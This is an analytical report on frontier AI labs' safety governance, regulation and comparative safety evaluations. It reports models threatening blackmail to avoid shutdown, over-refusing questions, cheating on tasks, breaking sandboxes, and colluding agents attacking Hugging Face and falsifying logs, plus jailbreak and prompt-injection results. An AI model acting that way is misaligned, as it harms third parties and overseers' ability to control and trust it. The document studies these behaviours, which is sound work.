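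OpenAI's structure came under more direct pressure from investors. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors gained the right to ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. A larger round in 2025, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, was worth up to $40 billion to OpenAI, but only $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. It abandoned that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the non-profit holds about a quarter of the company, appoints its directors and keeps a safety committee that can halt a release. The attorneys general did more to preserve the non-profit's control than its own board could in 2023.

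Voting rules like these affect only one of the ways investors put pressure on a lab. A company that spends heavily on computing has to keep raising money or selling more, and Anthropic has signed deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even founders who can outvote all their shareholders need people to buy the next issue of shares. Employees who hold shares can now see every day how much a fall in the price has cost them. Large customers can also leave, as the dispute over data retention showed.

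Investors can occasionally push a lab to keep its safety commitments. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices, which gives Anthropic a new reason to describe its practices accurately. The risk of a lawsuit could also lead it to promise less.

### What the commitments that held have in common

Publicity helps hold a lab to its promises, but it isn't enough. OpenAI could give its Superalignment team too little computing power for months because nobody outside could see how much it received. Anthropic's promise to pause was among the best-known in the industry, and the company still withdrew it, though publicity forced it to explain itself and offer something in exchange.

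Rivals' behaviour matters less than one would expect from the competitor clauses. OpenAI delayed training some of its models two months before Anthropic did, and the heads of the other leading companies had endorsed a slower pace, which must have made Anthropic's delay easier. But in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic didn't give way even after a rival took the business within hours.

The kind of loss Anthropic faced explains more. Refusing the Pentagon lost it money and goodwill, but its models stayed as advanced as before and its other customers could still buy them. A six-week delay has a known minimum length, and research continues during it. The promise to pause could have kept Anthropic out of the race for as long as its safeguards fell short, and the data rule could have sent large customers to competitors for good. In these cases, Anthropic accepted losses that left it at the frontier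 and avoided those that might have removed it. Zarkesh saw the same reluctance to fall behind from inside the company, and one would expect it from a strategy that depends on being at the front.

It also seems easier to refuse something specific than to keep supplying something. Anthropic only had to keep refusing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and anyone could have seen if it gave in. OpenAI would have had to provide computing power every month while every team with a product to ship wanted it too.

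There are few cases, nearly all from two companies, and other explanations would fit them about as well. The delay is also only days old. In January, Amodei will have to decide whether the security and alignment work is good enough. By then, competitors may have released stronger models and customers will be asking for the next Claude, so extending the delay would be harder than announcing it was.

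## Safety decisions that outside rules leave to the lab

When Amodei decides in January whether Anthropic's security and alignment work is good enough to start pretraining, no law will define "good enough." The European Union, California and New York have passed rules for frontier labs, but those rules leave most such decisions to the companies. If those decisions affect how dangerous the models are, a lab's safety culture would matter even if every lab had to follow the same rules.

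### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most advanced models, who can meet them by following its voluntary Code of Practice. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

The code's safety chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, the lab defines tiers of capability and explains which it considers acceptable, and with what safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin for error. By the day of release, it must normally send the EU's AI Office a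 report justifying the decision.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these larger companies to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state.

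New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main addition is an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further regulations. Illinois has a broadly similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

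| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Commission can enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| The lab's own use of a model | The lab must judge the risk acceptable | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
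| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Commission can also demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the American penalties, which are small beside these powers. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

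All three sets of rules start from a plan that the lab writes. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why California took this approach in SB 53. Legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. The state therefore trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it leaves the checking to government bodies.

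Suppose one lab's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model makes a novice 10% more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen, and another's requires them only once the novice is three times as likely to succeed. Both labs comply with SB 53, which sets no minimum. A lab can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Purnell, in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, called Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the industry so far. Anthropic could still have removed that promise if it had been part of a framework under SB 53.

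The European code is harder to weaken in this way, because a signatory's framework must be at least "state-of-the-art" and the AI Office receives every update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices".

### Why nobody can write the whole rule

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Two companies signing a long agreement can't foresee everything that will happen, and some of what they do foresee is too hard to describe or to prove in court. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. They called this the residual right of control, and it normally belongs to the owner. Laws have gaps for the same reasons, and the lab makes the decisions they leave out.

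Some safety decisions fall to the lab because they involve situations too new for rules to have anticipated. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, hardly anyone would have thought of a rule about how long to wait before restarting a test in which models had worked together to escape. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic at first asked mainly for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but much less clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law could have burdened everyone and missed the real risks.

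The lab also learns the facts about its models first. An engineer may notice a model behaving strangely months before a regulator hears that the model exists. Amodei cites a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs.

Even a regulator who hears about a problem may not be able to prove it. Contract economists distinguish between what the people involved can observe and what they can verify to a court. Everyone on a team may know that they rushed a test, but the report shows only that they ran it and what the score was.

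In 1997 Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this reasoning to private prisons. A contractor that runs a prison for a fixed fee keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong incentive to cut costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid, such as hiring cheaper and less experienced guards. A lab in a race has a similar incentive to save time wherever the rules allow it. On this theory, a lab will usually use its discretion to move faster unless the people making the decisions care about safety for its own sake or expect to bear the consequences. The lab's culture is therefore important, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to be good.

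Legislators can cover some of the gaps with general standards, which apply even to cases nobody foresaw. The EU code, for example, repeatedly calls for "appropriate" measures, which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. However, the lab decides first what is appropriate, and the AI Office can disagree only later and with less information.

### Training

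Before anyone can test a model, the lab has to choose which behaviour to reward. The EU code requires a signatory to give the AI Office a specification that covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse, but the lab decides the content.

OpenAI had a written principle against flattery when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people anyway, praising bad ideas and encouraging users' anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

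OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's release process included no test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. It released the new version, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to give such qualitative doubts more weight and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

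None of the three sets of rules would clearly have applied. Flattery isn't one of the code's four named dangers unless it amounts to large-scale manipulation. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator could require a flattery test now that the problem is well known, but in April 2025 the outcome depended on how seriously managers took a few people's hunch.

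Labs face a similar choice when something looks odd during a training run. A model's score on a set of programming tasks might jump overnight because of a real advance, a bug in the scoring, or a model that has learned to cheat. Suppose the computers cost $2 million a day, finding the cause takes four days, and the cause is harmless nine times out of ten. Each pause would cost $8 million, or $80 million for every real problem found, not counting ground lost to competitors. A rule that labs must stop whenever something looks odd would make training almost impossible, but a rule that they must stop only when something is dangerous leaves them to decide what is dangerous.

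The EU code requires light tests during development, but the lab chooses when to run them. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but does not mention the decision to continue training. Safety then depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, as Amodei put it, and California mostly leaves that decision to the developer while a model is unfinished.

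### Testing

How thoroughly a lab tests a model can determine what it finds. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, a lab that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a lab that makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The first lab could usually report truthfully that it had tested for the behavior and found nothing.

The EU code comes closest to setting an amount of testing. It requires methods that are at least state of the art and suggests allowing 20 business days or more for most kinds of test. SB 53 has no fixed testing regime, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

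Bloomberg Businessweek described one such decision in May 2025. In mid-February, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and rivals were hurrying out their own models. The team that tests for such dangers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei recalled answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." The team worked with outside biosecurity experts for almost a week and concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late.

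The Responsible Scaling Policy already required Anthropic to find out whether the model had crossed the policy's threshold, but it did not settle whether 72 sleepless hours were enough to do so. A chief executive with different priorities could have accepted the offer and still complied with the policy. However, the story comes largely from Amodei, and the delay lasted only days. Such a serious doubt arising so close to the release also reflects less well on Anthropic. The EU code, published five months later, would probably have required more time, although Anthropic had presumably done some testing before the alarm.

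Test results near a threshold are often ambiguous. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Stronger safeguards would cost the lab 1 unit in money and lost business. Without them, a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm on average, 5 of them to the lab. On average, the safeguards would therefore prevent 5 units of harm (10% of 50), including half a unit to the lab (10% of 5). A lab that counts everyone's losses would add the safeguards, while a lab that counts only its own would not, even if both had the same test results and the same threshold in their frameworks.

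Three months later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists make biological weapons, Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME, citing the company's chief scientist. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code existed yet to require such caution.

According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests in which they operated a computer, and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. Anthropic's report was mostly about harm the models might do without a malicious user, and it rated that risk as low but not negligible. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding. But it also decided that the models could stay on sale, and no law defines when a risk that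 isn't negligible becomes too high.

### Use, release and the cost of caution

A lab usually has a new model for weeks or months before its customers do. During that time its own staff use the model, often to write code for the next one. A loss of control could first happen then, but the lab's legal duties are lighter than at release. The EU code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and mostly lighter checks before that. California receives the lab's quarterly summary in confidence, and SB 53 gives the state no power to limit what the lab does with the model.

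Anthropic had a Mythos-class model from February 2026 but did not release one to the public until June, because such models can find software flaws.

SB 53 would hardly have covered the danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that finds software flaws for a human hacker seems to fit neither category. The EU code covers automated discovery of software flaws, but the lab would still have set its own tier and decided whether limited access was enough.

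Anthropic gave up some months of general sales of its best model while rivals kept releasing models. Another company with the same test results might not have broken any American law by releasing Mythos in February with a few extra filters.

Anthropic's caution about biology also burdens people outside the company. It tightened its biology filters because its current models can complete more complex scientific work than last year's, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The filters restrict a wide range of questions about dual-use research, which can serve medicine as well as weapons. Someone studying how a virus spreads to make a vaccine may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to make the virus spread faster.

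Suppose a lab receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. One filter stops nine of the ten but also blocks 1% of the legitimate questions, or about 10,000 a day. A stricter filter stops all ten but blocks 5%, or about 50,000. Whether stopping the tenth person justifies blocking another 40,000 questions from researchers and students every day depends on how likely that person is to succeed, which nobody knows.

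In the preamble to the EU code, signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but each lab has to interpret "unduly" for itself. Identifying people who are planning harm is also difficult. One of the cases Anthropic publicised involved a military institution doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. An expert quoted in a story about the case called the research concerning, but said nobody knew whether it was meant for a weapon.

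### Reporting an embarrassing incident

So far, the law is more specific about incidents than about anything else, but it has still left out a major one. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to that year's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

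The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The legislators had in mind disasters and scheming models, but the actual incident was a group of agents breaking into another company's computers to improve a test score.

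The EU code requires a lab to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. That rule would fit the attack better, though it is less clear whether EU law applies to a model that nobody has put on the market.

Anthropic reported its own three incidents of unauthorised access in July, though California's definition probably did not require it to. It also had discretion over how to explain them, and used it badly when it blamed a misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, an explanation it later walked back. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company can give an incomplete and convenient explanation without breaking the rule.

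Governments can close a gap once they have seen it. In September, after several incidents of this kind, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York's regulator will be able to write rules without waiting for a new law. If governments use these powers well, the gaps will be smaller in a year, though the models will also be different by then.

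### How far outside checks could replace judgement

Embedded evaluators would address part of the problem, because somebody outside the lab would learn the facts at about the same time as the staff. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in April 2025 could have heard the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But today's evaluators can only report what they see. Unless a regulator can act on the report, the lab still makes the decision, although it may decide differently when it knows somebody is watching.

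A licence would transfer one decision, whether a model is safe enough to release, from the lab to the government. In his essay on policy, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them.

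Licensing also has limits in aviation. The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' own employees for much of its certification work, because they know the aircraft best. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had played down a new flight-control system to the regulator. Licensing probably still makes flying much safer, but in an industry where designs change slowly and investigators have decades of accidents to learn from. A licence to release a model would also come too late for the decisions a lab makes during training and internal use.

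Liability for harm gives a lab a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, even without a rule requiring it, including those that only its own engineers could think of. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in the 1980s that this fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. It prevents $5 billion of harm on average, but a lab with $500 billion to lose saves only $0.5 billion in expected damages, so it would skip the precaution. Liability should therefore work fairly well for ordinary accidents and badly for the worst ones. The RAISE Act, as printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not let victims sue over violations, although it does not affect their rights under other laws.

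Together, these measures could take many decisions away from the labs or change the incentives behind them, but they would still leave some decisions to the labs. Somebody has to decide which of a hundred strange results deserves a week's work, and a regulator who made that decision would need the lab's information and staff and would have to work the same hours. I suspect the most important remaining decisions concern training and internal use, where things happen early and fast.

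A lab's judgement matters where outside rules leave it discretion, but that isn't a reason to welcome the discretion. OpenAI used its freedom to release GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic used its own to hold Mythos back, and also to abandon its promise to pause. Bad judgement matters as much as good judgement, and competition pushes every lab's judgement in the same direction.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell good judgement from luck. Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of a serious incident with each release, a careless one has a 10% chance, and an observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either. After five releases without an incident, the observer should be only about 60% confident that the lab is careful. It takes 20 such releases to reach 85%, and few labs will release that many models before the technology changes enough to make the early ones irrelevant.

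A good outcome may not show whether the decision behind it was good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned out to be below the threshold, so the public would have been just as safe if Amodei had accepted the 72-hour offer. Declining it was a good decision because of what he knew at the time, and outsiders know about it only because he and his staff described it to a reporter.

Regulators can judge such decisions better if the lab has to write down its reasons before anybody knows the outcome, as the EU code requires. A signatory's report on a model must justify accepting the risk in detail, describe how the company made the decision, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. An inspector can then compare what the lab expected with what happened for many models, including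 those that caused no trouble.

The code also commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, or managers acting on what employees report through internal channels. The nuclear advisory group did something similar after Chernobyl when it looked for visible signs of an attitude. The code's signs are only examples, so a lab can choose others, and a company can easily make a survey of its own employees look reassuring. The surveys would be more useful if the AI Office ran them. When the code appeared, the independent experts who had led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, because people with technical knowledge have to read what the labs send in.

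## Whether labs with different safety practices build models of different risk

Until regulators run such surveys, outsiders have to judge a lab's safety practices mostly by what it publishes. The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute regularly asks independent experts to grade the leading companies. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the previous edition, as Fortune (2025) reported.

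If good practices lead to safer models, labs with better grades for their practices should have models that do better in safety tests. The Index's overall grade can't show whether this is true, because it combines practices with test results. Five of the Index's six domains cover what a company does, such as how it assesses risks, governs itself and plans for AI that exceeds human ability. The sixth, current harms, includes the scores of the company's models on public safety benchmarks. In the table below, the middle column averages each company's letter grades in the five practice domains, where an A counts as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

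| Company | Average grade for practices | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.5 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.1 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 | C |
| Meta | 1.1 | D- |
| xAI | 0.5 | F |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.3 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0.1 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.1 | F |

The top three companies lead on both measures, but the order below them changes. Alibaba and Z.ai got better grades for current harms than Meta, whose practices scored more than twice as high as theirs. But the current-harms grade is only a rough measure of the models, because it also covers privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military work. The reviewers criticised even Anthropic over military work, citing a reported link between its models and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei has conceded that he doesn't know how the military used the system there, but says this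 did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

Seven experts assigned the grades from evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence was mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so a company that works carefully but says little about it will look much like one that does nothing. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The institute organised the statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute.

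The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful, and that its focus on practices it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture. Other ratings don't offer much independent confirmation, because the Index uses evidence from both SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, a website that has tracked their safety research.

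### What shared tests found in 2025

Labs mostly test their own models by their own methods, which makes the results hard to compare. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI addressed this by running their internal tests on each other's models, with some of the models' filters relaxed. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, was at least as well behaved overall as its own Claude models. It found two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, much more likely to help with harmful requests.

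OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at putting an operator's instructions above a user's, but worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made fewer errors than OpenAI's models but were less useful. Neither lab's models did clearly better overall, and one of the widest differences was between models from the same company.

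Anthropic had published a broader comparison that June, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials. GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misread the scenario, and made the threat in 9% of trials in a version adapted for it.

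Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways out, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the ranking of the models conflicts with the companies' grades, since Anthropic had the best safety practices and a model tied for the worst result. Anthropic also published the result, and designing and publishing such tests is presumably the sort of conduct that earned it the grade.

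### Helping people who mean harm

The labs differ much more in how well their models resist misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on. The US government treats DeepSeek as a strategic rival, but a gap that large would be hard to produce by choosing questions that favor the American models.

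*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to break a model's safeguards reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It covers four leading models tested under identical conditions in July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a method that worked on nearly any request would cost at least $14,000. The attacks broke the safeguards of both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least one of them for less than a hundredth of that amount.

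Google's result doesn't match its grade, because its practices scored almost as well as OpenAI's and far better than xAI's. Its newer models may have narrowed the gap. Gray Swan, which sells private safety tests to AI developers, also publishes a public set called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical weapon at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November, and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

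If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once 95% of the time against the Google model and 51% of the time against OpenAI's. That probably overstates how much persistence helps, judging by a test of 15 models with downloadable weights, described in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Arena, a company that ranks models, gave each model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each, in a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs. If runs were independent, that rate would have produced at least one success for 56% of requests, but the actual figure was 28.8%. The models must have refused most requests every time and helped fairly consistently with a minority.

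Compliance rates also varied widely among those 15 models. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Moonshot and MiniMax are both Chinese, so a lab's country is a poor guide to how its models behave. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before it declined.

A lab's filters matter a lot in such comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that tests commercial models as their makers serve them and downloadable models without any separate filters, because that is how a determined attacker would encounter them. The index also deducts points when a model refuses harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

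One would expect a lab's priorities to affect misuse most, because a company willing to annoy some customers can put a filter around a finished model. The evidence fits this expectation. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on misuse, xAI and DeepSeek did badly, and the differences were often tenfold or more.

### Cheating on the task

Most worries about losing control of AI concern what a model does without being asked to cause harm. The most common such behaviour that testers can count is cheating, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. Each had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits. An automated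 monitor then read the record of every attempt.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models over 475 runs each. The rates ranged from 11.4% to 14.1% for OpenAI's models, and were 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Claude Mythos Preview. The average gap between the companies is about four percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if the runs were independent. They aren't quite independent, because the models attempted the same tasks repeatedly, so the evidence for a difference is moderate. The rates are minimums because the cheating monitor misses some cases.

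AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It concluded that a lab's training methods, including its alignment training, substantially affect cheating, which leaves some room for a lab's choices to matter. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of lab. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, and reported in *Every Model Cheats* (2026) that all but one model cheated under the ordinary instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions,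 so the results are more reliable for models in general than for any particular one.

Gray Swan's December results for ordinary office and programming tasks show a much wider spread. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with downloadable weights from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

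The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the difference between 4% and 51% is too large for these margins to explain. On this evidence, there is a real gap between xAI and the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, but no reliable order between those two. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's tests and more in Gray Swan's.

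The ranking changes again for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A lab can evidently be good at one kind of safety and mediocre at another, and a single grade does not show the difference.

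### What happened outside the tests

Grok's failures are the easiest to connect with its maker's practices. In July 2025, after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions, it praised Hitler in posts on X, and the company apologised. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok's image tools to make sexualised pictures of real women, and some that appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the tools produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI then restricted the feature. Google and OpenAI also offered image generators but had no failure on that scale. Filters that competitors already used would have prevented most of this.

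Companies with better safety grades also face claims of serious harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. Courts have not decided most of these claims, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will attract more claims than one with few users.

The most alarming incidents came from the companies with the best grades in the Index. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, when OpenAI led the field in risk assessment. About five weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files,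 and some 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to understand the program that scored their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July were less severe, as Amodei pointed out in September, and involved far less cooperation between agents.

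Another incident involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that AISI was testing. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test, and had tried to compromise software that outsiders maintained. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

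AISI then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, but it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested.

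Weak containment and a badly behaved model both contributed to the incident at OpenAI, and better practices might have fixed the containment without changing the model's behavior. The AISI incident provides little evidence about Anthropic's containment, because the model was running on someone else's computers. It is evidence only about the model, which came from Anthropic, the company with the best grades for safety practices.

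### One lab's models, months apart

Anthropic's later models behaved very differently. The company tests whether a model will use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

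That is a twelvefold fall at one company within months, whereas the highest rate in AISI's July comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than twice the lowest. Rates on a single Gray Swan test also varied widely within companies. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, though the worst of them belongs to a line of smaller, cheaper models. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closer to one another, at 0.8%, 4.1% and 8.0%.

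Anthropic's safety culture is very unlikely to have improved twelvefold between the summer and the autumn, so something more specific must explain most of the change. A comparison of the labs based on Mythos 5 might have ranked Anthropic last, and one made a few months later might have ranked it near the top.

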